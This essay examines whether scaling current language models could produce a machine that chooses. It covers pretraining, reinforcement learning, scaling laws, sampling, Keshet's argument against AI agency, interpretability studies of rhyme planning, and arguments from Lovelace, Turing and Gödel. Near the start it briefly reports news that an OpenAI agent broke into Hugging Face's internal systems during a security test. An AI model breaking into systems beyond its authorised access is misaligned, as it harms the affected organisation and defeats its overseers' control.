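# Can scaling up present AI produce a machine that chooses, or would that take a different kind of machine?

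## What is being claimed when people say that scale will never give a machine choice?

Some scientists and philosophers hold that no further increase in scale will turn a present AI model into something that chooses. To choose, in the ordinary sense, is to consider more than one course of action and settle on one for a reason. The recent debate has mostly been about generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code after training on very large collections of human work. The best-known examples are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies have improved these models in good part by increasing their scale, meaning the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation that go into them. Those who disagree with the claim hold that choice depends on how a system is organised and how it behaves, and that some present systems already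 qualify.

The sceptical view reached newspaper readers in July 2026, after OpenAI said that one of its AI agents had broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test. The National's editorial *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) said the systems had behaved "exactly as they were designed to – by us". In Mint's opinion article *Microsoft AI CEO*, the chief executive of Microsoft AI called AI agents "sequence completion engines" and denied that they have any underlying motivations. Two physiologists, Noble and Noble, make a more scholarly case in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*. They argue that people who worry about superintelligent machines should worry about agency, not intelligence, and that AI "as currently conceived" poses no threat of responsible agency.

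All three statements are about present systems, so they don't by themselves show that scale will never give a machine choice. The article in Mint even suggests that AI agents could change, since it goes on to insist that they must remain as they are if humanity is to flourish. There would be little reason to insist on this if they could not change.

In November 2026, the neuroscientist Paul Verschure, of Miguel Hernández University of Elche in Spain, published two papers on free will in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. He treats free will as a product of evolution that researchers can measure, through six capacities, in people and in machines. According to *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), an article from RUVID, a network of Valencian universities, he wants to know how to tell an AI system that acts as an autonomous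 agent from a tool whose goals and rules come from outside. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* describes both papers as offering a theory and a plan for testing it, and reports no claim that generative AI or greater scale cannot yield choice, though his work could easily be cited for the view that chatbots will never choose. EcoAvant's *Libre albedrío medible* (2026) quotes him as saying that freedom is not a property that a system either has or lacks. A set of tests that a machine might pass to some degree is also hard to reconcile with the idea that no machine could pass them.

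### How a present system is made

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Given "She put the kettle on the", a model might assign 0.5 to "stove", 0.2 to "hob" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. To produce text, a program usually picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the end of the string and runs the function again.

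"Next-token prediction" refers only to the procedure used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The training program gives the model a stretch of text whose continuation the program already has. It then computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "stove" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the model gave it only 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats the process over an enormous amount of text.

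Critics often describe the whole technology in these terms. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls a language model a set of numerical rules that shift words towards their most plausible neighbours. Bryson (2025), in *Sense of sentience*, writes that such a model predicts the average thing to say next in a context. "Average" is loose, because the model assigns each possible continuation its own probability rather than blending them into one, so a rare continuation still turns up occasionally. Both descriptions are fair enough as accounts of pretraining. Bryson adds that companies afterwards pay people to produce more training data, which makes the output more likely to come from an "appropriate" part of the model, and customise the predictions with what each user has said before.

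These descriptions leave out reinforcement learning, which doesn't require any text to imitate. The model writes a whole answer, and a person, a second model or an automatic check (such as running tests on computer code) gives it a score, called the reward. The training program then makes answers that earned high rewards more probable. The model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but those probabilities no longer estimate what a human writer would have written, at least where the reward has shifted them. So "it only predicts the next word" is true of the form of the output but misleading about the training that shaped it.

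The last ingredient is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. When the model's output contains a command, such as a web search, the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished. Companies call the model and scaffold together an agent. In philosophy an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, and people disagree about how much more a system needs to count as one.

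Pretraining and reinforcement learning adjust the same parameters without changing the network's architecture, which is how its parts are arranged and connected. The scaffold is outside that architecture.

### What a scaling law predicts

Much of the confidence in scale came from scaling laws, formulas that relate the size of a training run to the loss at the end of it. A well-known one from 2022 has the form

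$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token on text the model has not seen, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers find the constants $E$, $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ by fitting the formula to many finished training runs. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because human writing is not perfectly predictable.

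Suppose, for illustration, that $E$ is 1.70, the term for model size is 0.08, the term for data is 0.16, and the exponent $a$ is one third. The loss is then 1.94. Doubling the number of parameters divides the size term by the cube root of 2, about 1.26, so it falls from 0.08 to about 0.063 and the loss falls to about 1.92. The (geometric) average probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from roughly 14.4% to 14.6%. Each further doubling lowers the loss by less, and the loss can't fall below 1.86 unless the data grow too.

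Every quantity in the formula is either an amount of something or an error in predicting text. None of them stands for a goal, an alternative or a reason, so we cannot use the formula to predict that a larger model will begin to choose, or at what size. For the same reason, we cannot use it to rule out that a larger model will choose. An ability that shows in only a few tokens, such as getting the last step of a long proof right, could appear while the average loss barely moves, so a smooth curve is no evidence that nothing of interest has changed inside the model. The formula also describes only pretraining, not what reinforcement learning or a scaffold adds.

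### A thermostat and a chess program

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things, and two familiar machines are enough to pull them apart.

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer. This is *selection*, a process that ends in one of several possible outputs. A switch closes when a reading crosses a threshold, and nothing in the thermostat represents the warm room and the cold room as two prospects to compare.

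A traditional chess program does more. It lists the legal moves, plays each one forward on an internal copy of the board, scores the resulting positions and picks the move with the best score. It represents its alternatives and weighs them by a goal, so it chooses, in a modest sense of the word. The goal also affects which move it picks. If a programmer changes the scoring so that bishops count for more than rooks, the program will start giving up rooks to keep bishops.

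In this modest sense, machines were choosing long before anyone trained a large language model, and scale had little to do with it. Someone who says that scale will never give a machine choice must then mean either that language models do nothing resembling the chess program's comparison of moves, or that "choice" requires something the chess program also lacks.

People who make this claim usually mean that the machine would lack *autonomy*. Engineers use this word for working without supervision. An autonomous weapon in this sense may fire without a person's approval, but it may not choose the aims of the war or change sides. In the debate about choice, autonomy means acting on goals or norms that are in some sense the system's own, and leaving a chess program to play unsupervised brings it no closer to that. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that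 AI agents and organisms both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that the agents' purposes are at present imposed from outside, while the organisms' purposes are their own.

"Their own" is hard to define. On a workable reading, a goal is a system's own if it arises from the system's needs, history or reflection and is not simply set by a designer or user. Requiring that nothing outside the system influenced the goal would be too strict, because people would fail too. Evolution gave them hunger, and their parents gave them many of their values. Many cases are still unclear under the looser reading. A goal that emerges from reinforcement learning has a history of a sort, yet the designer picked the reward. The phrase in The National, that the systems behaved as designed, leaves out this difficulty. Engineers design the training process and the reward, but they do not write out the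 resulting behaviour, which can surprise them.

*Free will* is the most contested of the four words. One version, which philosophers call functional free will, requires only three things, whatever the underlying physics: the system is an intentional agent, it has real alternatives, and it controls what it does. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports a study by its assistant professor Martela, who took these conditions from the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Christian List. He applied them to two agents driven by language models, Voyager, which plays the video game *Minecraft*, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone. Martela concludes that both seem to meet all three conditions, because people have to assume free will in such agents to understand and predict them.

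One of the two cases, the drone, is invented, so it shows only what would follow if a drone worked that way. It is also unclear how widely the reasoning applies. A person playing against the chess program does best by assuming that it wants to win and sees its options, which seems to be a reason to credit it with free will. A defender of the functional account can accept that result or require more flexibility than a single board game calls for. Either way, "free will" here means much less than most people would assume if they read it in a newspaper headline.

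*How a non-conscious robot could be an agent* (Søvik, 2022) describes the same split in the debate on whether robots can be moral agents. "Standardists" require particular internal states, such as rationality, free will or consciousness, while "functionalists" judge by behaviour and reactions. So two people could agree on every fact about how Voyager works and still disagree about whether it chooses.

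Language makes the question harder because a chatbot, unlike a thermostat, can write "I decided". Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, argues that throughout human evolution fluent and responsive talk came only from living bodies that had to keep themselves going, so people read such talk as a sign of agency even when they know that the system has no inner life. This is a hypothesis, and it predicts that people will respond to the signals a system gives off, whatever they believe about it. If she is right, the widespread impression that chatbots make decisions is poor evidence that they do, though it could still be correct.

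### Four different claims

Even with its terms defined, the sentence "scale will never give a machine choice" can make at least four different claims. Below, "present designs" means today's networks together with the kinds of scaffold now in use.

1. **The pretraining claim.** More pretraining on text, however much, will not produce a machine that chooses.
2. **The training claim.** No further training of present designs, of whatever kind, will produce one.
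3. **The algorithm claim.** No algorithm will produce one, on any hardware.
4. **The architecture claim.** Any machine that chose would need an architecture different from today's.

The algorithm claim entails the training claim. A trained model with its scaffold runs an algorithm, so if no algorithm is enough, no algorithm that training could produce is enough. The architecture claim also entails the training claim, because training changes the parameters but not the arrangement of the parts, so it can never supply a missing arrangement. The training claim entails the pretraining claim, since pretraining is one kind of training.

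None of these inferences holds in reverse. The table shows how four hypothetical discoveries would affect each claim, with "choice" used in the same sense throughout.

| Suppose someone built… | Pretraining claim | Training claim | Algorithm claim | Architecture claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a model of today's architecture that chose after pretraining on text alone | false | false | false | false |
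| a model of today's architecture that chose only after reinforcement learning | stands | false | false | false |
| a program with a new architecture that chose, on an ordinary computer | stands | stands | false | stands |
| a machine with a new architecture that chose by doing something no algorithm can do | stands | stands | stands | stands |

The pretraining claim, that predicting text will never amount to choosing, doesn't imply the architecture claim, that we need a different kind of machine. People slip most easily from the first to the second, but the same architecture can be trained differently. For example, a neural network trained to predict the next move from the records of a million amateur games will learn to blunder, because in many positions a blunder is what an amateur is likely to play. More records of the same kind will make it better at predicting amateurs' moves, blunders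 included. If the same network, with every layer and connection left in place, is then trained further by playing games with a reward for each win, it will blunder less often because the training signal has changed.

This shows that a limit on what one training signal can achieve is not necessarily a limit on the architecture, though it does not show that the second network chooses or that its goal is its own. Extending the claim from pretraining to the architecture requires a separate argument that no other training signal would produce a machine that chooses.

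Even the full training claim doesn't quite entail the architecture claim. Some parameter settings might make a present network choose even though no training procedure would ever find them. Or the missing thing might lie in the hardware, so that the same arrangement of parts would choose if it were made of living tissue. Most people who accept the training claim will dismiss both possibilities, perhaps rightly, but doing so requires extra premises. Because of the second possibility, the algorithm claim doesn't entail the architecture claim either.

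People often make the algorithm claim and the architecture claim together to argue that today's AI is the wrong sort of thing, but the two have opposite practical implications. If only the architecture is wrong, engineers should design a better one, and ordinary computers may be able to run it. If no algorithm is enough, writing a better program won't help.

People who make this claim rarely specify which of the four versions they mean. Noble and Noble use the phrase "as currently conceived", which could refer to how AI systems are trained or to how they are built. They also list algorithms with books and databases as intelligence that can be useful without ever bearing responsibility. This suggests the algorithm claim but doesn't state it, because something that can be useful without responsibility might still be able to acquire it. Shea more clearly rejects any "never" that covers all AI,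 because he thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own and already sees tiny hints of this. He also denies that such purposes depend on organic matter.

In Mint, the chief executive of Microsoft AI mentions evidence that consciousness may arise only in living systems. This would support the algorithm claim if choice requires consciousness, which is disputed. In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) examined philosophers' main conditions for moral responsibility. They found that an AI system could in principle meet the usual versions of two of them, control over one's actions and knowledge of what one is doing. This removes two possible grounds for the algorithm claim but leaves others, such as consciousness or life, open.

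The four claims also need different kinds of support. Observation can support the pretraining claim, because one can train larger models on text alone and see what they do, though even a long run of failures would not strictly prove a "never". Observation hardly helps with the algorithm claim, because the models built so far are a tiny sample of the possible algorithms. That claim needs an argument about what computation is and what choosing requires. Supporting the architecture claim means identifying a specific feature that choice requires and that no setting of a present network's parameters could supply.

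## Does a model choose when it predicts the next word?

A chatbot produces a word in two steps. The network computes some numbers, and then a program draws a token at random. This doesn't look much like settling on a course of action for a reason, so the pretraining claim, that no amount of text prediction will produce a machine that chooses, looks most convincing here. But an argument that one step involves no choice may not apply to the other.

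### From scores to a token

For each token in its vocabulary, the network computes a score, which can be any positive or negative number. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. It first divides every score by a number called the temperature, $T$, which the operator sets. The probability of token $i$, with score $z_i$, is then

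$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that "She put the kettle on the" had only three possible continuations, "stove" with a score of 2.0 and two others with scores of 1.0 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the program raises $e$ to each score, which gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. These add up to about 11.2, so "stove" gets a probability of 7.39 ÷ 11.2, or 66%. At a temperature of 0.5, the program first doubles the scores, which widens the gaps between them.

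| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 2.0 | 66% | 86% |
| hob | 1.0 | 24% | 12% |
| table | 0.1 | 10% | 2% |

The program then generates a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.66 gives "stove", one from 0.66 to 0.90 gives "hob", and a higher one gives "table". If the number is 0.70, the program outputs "hob" at a temperature of 1 and "stove" at 0.5, although the network computed the same scores both times. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls this a "weighted random choice process", but the draw only selects a word and doesn't compare the options.

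An operator can remove the variety in two ways. At a temperature of zero, the program normally skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score (called greedy decoding), so it always outputs "stove". Or the operator can fix the seed, the starting value from which a formula generates the "random" numbers. The program still outputs "hob" now and then, but at the same places in every run, as long as the scores stay the same.

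Neither setting changes the network. If the variety made an output a choice, an operator could turn a model's ability to choose on and off by changing one number.

In practice, the same question can get different answers even at a temperature of zero, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant figures adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the variation in answers to servers processing many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch can affect the order of addition, and users can't control which batch their request joins.

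These differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one comes top and so change all the text after it. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. After the lab rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. Other customers' traffic had therefore caused the variation, which might otherwise look like spontaneity in the model.

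Haim Sompolinsky, a physicist who studies the brain, reports something similar in an interview with Globes, an Israeli newspaper. When he removed the sources of randomness from a network in his laboratory, he got long answers that were identical throughout. He is equally unwilling to find a chooser in the noise of the human brain. It is tempting, he says, to imagine a self that slips into the randomness and picks between the options, but he sees no evidence of one. (Whether people can choose even if physical causes settle what they do is the old question of determinism and free will.)

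### Keshet's case against choice

Randomness, then, gives no support to the idea that a model chooses. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes the much stronger argument that nothing else in a language model supports it either. Joseph Keshet is an engineer at the Technion in Israel, and his main concern is moral responsibility. In outline, he argues:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
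2. To make commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to take their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean being about something, which has little to do with intending. Someone who sees a dog in a yard has a thought about the dog. The thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C is also about something in a way, but only because people read it as a temperature, and if it is faulty, it is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the thought's aboutness *intrinsic* and the thermometer's *derived*, and he puts a chatbot's sentences with the thermometer. Part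 of his reason is that a model trained only on text has tokens defined by other tokens, and no experience of the world to connect them to. He thinks models that also process images or sound do only slightly better, because text still dominates their output.

Keshet's example of a commitment is a promise. Someone who makes a promise knows what would count as keeping it and can later admit to breaking it. A model may write in one context that people ought to keep promises and in another that breaking them is fine, and Keshet says it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

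Keshet also denies that reasons guide what a model does. He argues that a model follows statistical correlations and does not weigh competing reasons and act on what it judges best, as a person does. He extends this to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps or compare several draft answers. These models select a draft by its likelihood, its agreement with other drafts or an external score, and he does not count any of these as recognising a reason as a reason.

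Even if all of this is right, it only supports a conclusion about responsibility. A two-year-old who takes the red cup because she likes red has made a choice, but nobody would hold her morally responsible for it. A conclusion about choice would have to come from the claims about reasons and alternatives that he uses to support the fourth premise.

The premise about commitment is fairly safe. Keshet contrasts a deliberate lie, which we blame, with harm done during an epileptic seizure, which we don't. Negligence is harder for him to explain, because we blame a driver who forgets the handbrake even though forgetting expresses no commitment. He could reply that the driver had earlier committed to driving carefully.

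Intrinsic intentionality is more of a problem because it is hard to say what gives a state meaning for the system itself. If the system only has to use the state when nobody is observing it, a thermostat qualifies, since its reading turns on the heating in an empty house. If conscious understanding is necessary, the argument depends on whether models are conscious, and a description of how they compute tokens doesn't settle that. Keshet stays neutral about what intrinsic intentionality physically consists in, which is reasonable but leaves him no way to check whether a given machine has it.

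His point about promises is stronger. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so nothing passes from one conversation to the next unless the scaffold stores it. A chatbot that promises something on Monday may have no trace of the promise on Tuesday. But a scaffold can supply the missing memory, and within a single conversation the promise is part of the text that the network processes, so it can affect everything that follows. If the model then writes "I broke my promise", that sentence may or may not accurately report something inside the model.

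Keshet's premise about free will assumes little about physics, because he accepts that a determined action can be free. He requires only that the agent respond to reasons and own the action. So he can't rule models out just because they are mechanisms, and his argument depends mostly on his claim that reasons do not guide them.

### Does a mapping leave no room for reasons?

Keshet's reason for that claim is that a model's operation is "fully characterized by probabilistic input-output mappings learned from data". A mapping specifies how probable each output is for each input, but not how the system gets from the input to the output.

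The chess program maps positions to moves, and in principle someone could print the whole mapping in a book, though the book would be too large to make in practice. The program compares moves by playing them forward, while a person using the book would look up each move without comparing it with others. Both would make the same moves, so we can't tell from the mapping alone whether a system weighs alternatives.

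The argument would also count against people. Sompolinsky expects that science will only ever predict an individual's acts as probabilities, and he considers such statistical laws perfectly good laws. If scientists had laws like these for a particular woman, they could assign probabilities to her actions in each situation, but she could still sometimes take an umbrella because it looks like rain.

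Keshet could reply that a model, unlike the woman, has nothing inside it except statistics. That is a claim about the mechanism, but his evidence is mostly about training. He points out that the training objective rewards statistical regularity rather than truth, that the model always receives the real preceding text rather than its own output (a method called teacher forcing), and that sampling happens only after training. This describes pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses answers that the model has sampled, so sampling is part of that training. Even in pretraining, what a process rewards doesn't determine what mechanism it will produce. Natural selection, for example, favours reproduction, and it has produced animals that can plan a route to water.

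In an appendix, Keshet answers the objection that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it does helps to predict it. He replies that a way of predicting something can be useful without showing what the thing is. This is a fair point, and it counts against Martela's argument that agents such as Voyager have free will because people must assume they do to understand them. Keshet is also right that a machine can produce moral arguments without taking a stance on them, but this doesn't show that no model takes one.

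Keshet's reply to functionalism is weaker. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role inside a system. Keshet answers that matching a person's input-output behaviour is not enough, but a functionalist would agree, since the causal roles lie between input and output. Compatibilists think that free will and determinism can both be true. He replies to them that models don't evaluate reasons or endorse their outputs, but this repeats the premise in dispute.

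"Recognising a reason as a reason" is also a high standard. A dog runs round a fence to reach its food because the fence is in the way, but it probably has no idea what a reason is. A lower standard would require only that something inside the system represents an aim or a consideration, and that the system's behaviour changes accordingly when that representation does. Researchers can test for this by examining the model's internal workings.

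### A rhyme planned in advance

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Individual units in a network tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. It has 30 million *features*, many of which become active for one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the word "rabbit". The researchers traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to an output. Because the imitation is imperfect, they checked their findings by suppressing or adding features in the original model and observing whether the output changed as predicted.

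Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas become active before it produces that answer. When researchers replaced these with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". So the model has an internal state that stands for Texas, and the later steps depend on that state.

For the rhyme, the researchers asked the model for a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model took the top-scoring token at every step, with no random draw, and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

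These features influenced the earlier words in the line as well as the last one. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They also took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it at the line break, and the model wrote lines that ended in "green". Adding it at other positions in the carrot poem had no such effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

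That 70% is how often the intervention worked, not how often the model plans its poems. When Lindsey and colleagues looked for features of planned words in poems the model wrote without interference, they found them in only about half. Either their tools missed the features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They also report that the tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes.

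### Looking for the plan in other models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment, because the model is private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) criticise the experiment for this and for relying on a few persuasive examples. They tried a simpler method on 23 models with published parameters, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion. They took the average internal state at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference at a single position while the model was writing. A model that would have written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

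To check whether the middle of the line led up to the rhyme, researchers deleted the first line and the final word, then had each model supply the missing final word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that "universal" is too strong. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as planning only if the model represents a later word and that representation causes the model both to produce the word and to output earlier words that fit it. (Ameisen also worked on the Anthropic study, so this is not a wholly independent check.) They tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to output "an" if "accountant"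 is coming. The largest model usually got "an" right, while the smallest always output "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying them corrected many of the failures.

Couplets were harder for the models. In the larger models, the researchers could change the rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line, so these models had a target sound. But they did little to prepare for it, since the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the words of the original line did.

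Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, help explain the disagreement. They found that a simple program could often read the coming rhyme from a large model's internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made the new line end in the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, although the estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. The swap did almost nothing in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. The rhyme could be read from their state at the line break, but they didn't use it there and kept drawing on the last word of the first line whenever the next word depended on the rhyme.

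Maar and colleagues made most of their changes at that last word. They too found a strong effect at the line break only in two Gemma models. A change at the last word may steer the rhyme by making the model proceed as if the first line had ended differently, which would not show that the model had settled on an ending in advance.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the clearest failure to find a plan, in open models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. In one model, Jacopin added a rhyming word's feature at the line break. That word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line didn't change. He then replaced the whole internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin doesn't think this refutes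 the Anthropic result, because his models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and his tools are much coarser.

The evidence that a model fixes the ending at the line break is therefore good for Claude 3.5 Haiku and some Gemma models, and poor or negative for most of the others. Scale seems to help within a family of models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters passed a test that a Llama model with 70 billion failed.

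Rhyme is also an unusually easy place to find planning. According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), models have distinct features for rhyming sounds, probably because poems and nursery rhymes are common in the training data. It found no equally clear features for code or cookery, so failing to find planning there wouldn't show that it is absent. But in ordinary text, Ma and Rui could predict the token eight places ahead no better than by guessing from word frequencies. We therefore can't assume that a chatbot has already planned the end of an ordinary sentence when it starts one. All of these models are small or old compared with the largest systems in use in late 2026, which may plan more.

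### Is a planned rhyme a choice?

At each step, Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs only a prediction of the next word, but its prediction of "like" depended partly on "rabbit", the rhyme it had planned for three words later. These facts are compatible because poets work towards their rhymes, so a system predicts a poet's next word better if it takes account of where the line is going.

Training a model to predict the next word can therefore also lead it to plan, at least in some models. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in models that had only been pretrained, and stronger signs after further training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining puts only weak pressure on a model to plan, because teacher forcing supplies the right word even when the model has failed to prepare for it. A model that has to continue from its own mistakes, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, may face more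 pressure to plan.

These results count against the broadest version of Keshet's claim. A state that represents "rabbit" guided the words leading up to it, and those words changed to fit when the state changed. Keshet could still rightly say that the model learned all of this from statistics. But the results show that statistical learning can produce a mechanism that works towards a target, so the fact that a model learned from statistics is no reason to deny that it has such a mechanism.

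But the chess program also compares where its moves lead. In the couplet, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, so the model represented alternatives, but nobody has shown that it evaluated them. One may simply have been more strongly active than the other. The lines ending in "green" are slight evidence against evaluation, because some of them followed a first line ending in "light", and the model wrote towards "green" even though it spoiled the rhyme. But the researchers had forced that word on the model, so we can learn little from this about how it settles on an ending without their intervention.

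The person who asked for a couplet gave the model the aim of rhyming. The model could still be choosing in the modest sense, since a programmer gave the chess program its aim too, but the rhyme is no evidence of autonomy. It is also weak evidence of commitment as Keshet understands it, because the plan for "rabbit" had to last for only one line of verse, whereas someone who makes a promise may have to keep it for years.

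## Can anything that runs an algorithm choose?

The algorithm claim is that no algorithm, on any hardware, will ever produce a machine that chooses. On this view, however far ahead a program plans, it is still carrying out instructions. The objection is older than the electronic computer. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace discussed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In a passage reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned readers against exaggerating its powers. The engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that is true of every machine, then whenever a machine seems to choose, a person has already made the choice by giving the order.

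Alan Turing, one of the mathematicians who worked out what computers can and can't do, took up Lovelace's remark a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He pointed out that Babbage's Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with the right program, enough storage and enough time, it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have too, and Lovelace had no evidence of it. The same reasoning applies to choice if choosing depends on what a machine computes and not on what it is made of. In that case, if any digital computer can choose, so can an ordinary one with the right program and enough storage and time.

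Turing also says that machines often surprise him, usually because he has calculated hastily. He didn't expect this to silence his critics, and it shouldn't, because a roulette wheel surprises people too. But he uses it to show that it is a mistake to assume that someone who knows a set of rules sees all their consequences at once.

Turing's remarks on learning are a better answer to Lovelace. He suggests writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expects the teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the machine. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes although nobody programmed it to, and Anthropic's researchers had expected to find it improvising.

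A critic can reply that fixed rules governed the training all along. Turing accepts this. He says the rules that change in a learning machine are less ambitious and hold only for a time, and he compares this to the Constitution of the United States. Its drafters set out how Congress may pass laws, but they did not pass every law since. Similarly, engineers who specify a training procedure have not ordered everything the trained model does.

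### Determinism and dice

Someone may accept all this and still object that a computer never has more than one thing it can do. A system is *deterministic* if its complete state and its input leave only one possible next state. Choosing requires at least two options that are really open, so on this view a deterministic computer never chooses, however much its output surprises us. *Free will as structured unpredictability* describes the general view, which philosophers call incompatibilism, that strict determinism leaves no genuine alternatives.

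The argument is valid, but it applies to any deterministic system, not just computers. If human brains are deterministic, it implies that people never choose either, and some philosophers accept that conclusion. Anyone who uses the argument to conclude that people choose and machines don't must add that human decisions are not determined, and explain how being undetermined would make them choices.

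Suppose a hospital robot taking medicine to a ward can go left or right. It scores the left corridor 9, because it is clear, and the right corridor 2, because beds are blocking it. A deterministic robot goes left every time. Now suppose an engineer adds a random device, so that on 10% of trips the robot ignores its scores and follows a coin toss. It now has two open futures, but on 5% of trips it goes right, into the beds, although everything it has computed favours going left. The device has made the robot less predictable by weakening the connection between its reasons and its actions. If we wanted the robot to control what it does, we would want to strengthen that connection.

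The robot could instead use the coin only when both corridors score 5, so that it has good reason to go whichever way it goes. The coin would then no longer send it into the beds, but it would still settle which way the robot goes, and the robot doesn't control the coin. Robert Kane, a philosopher who held that free will requires indeterminism, argued that quantum physics could allow for it. But the same problem arises for a woman torn between two jobs if a quantum event in her brain settles the matter. She has good reasons to take either job, but it is hard to see how the event gives her any more control over which one she takes.

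Even if indeterminism did help, it would not distinguish people from machines, because engineers can connect a computer to a device that generates random numbers from quantum events. Few people who make the algorithm claim would say that connecting such a device gives a chatbot the power of choice. Turing notes that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. He adds that one can't normally tell from observing a machine whether it has such an element, since a program that follows the digits of π can have a similar effect. He also wrote a small program that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its output to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

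Another argument for the algorithm claim comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so no algorithm can capture what the mathematician does. The standard reply is that the statement is guaranteed to be true only if the system is consistent. To outdo an algorithm that matched her own reasoning, the mathematician would have to know that it never leads to a contradiction, and people can't be sure of that about their own reasoning. Turing had already considered an argument of this kind, and replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of similar limits. He added that a person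 who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about mathematical insight, their conclusion would bear on choice only if choosing required the same insight, and a child who can't follow Gödel's proof can still choose between two cups.

### List's three conditions

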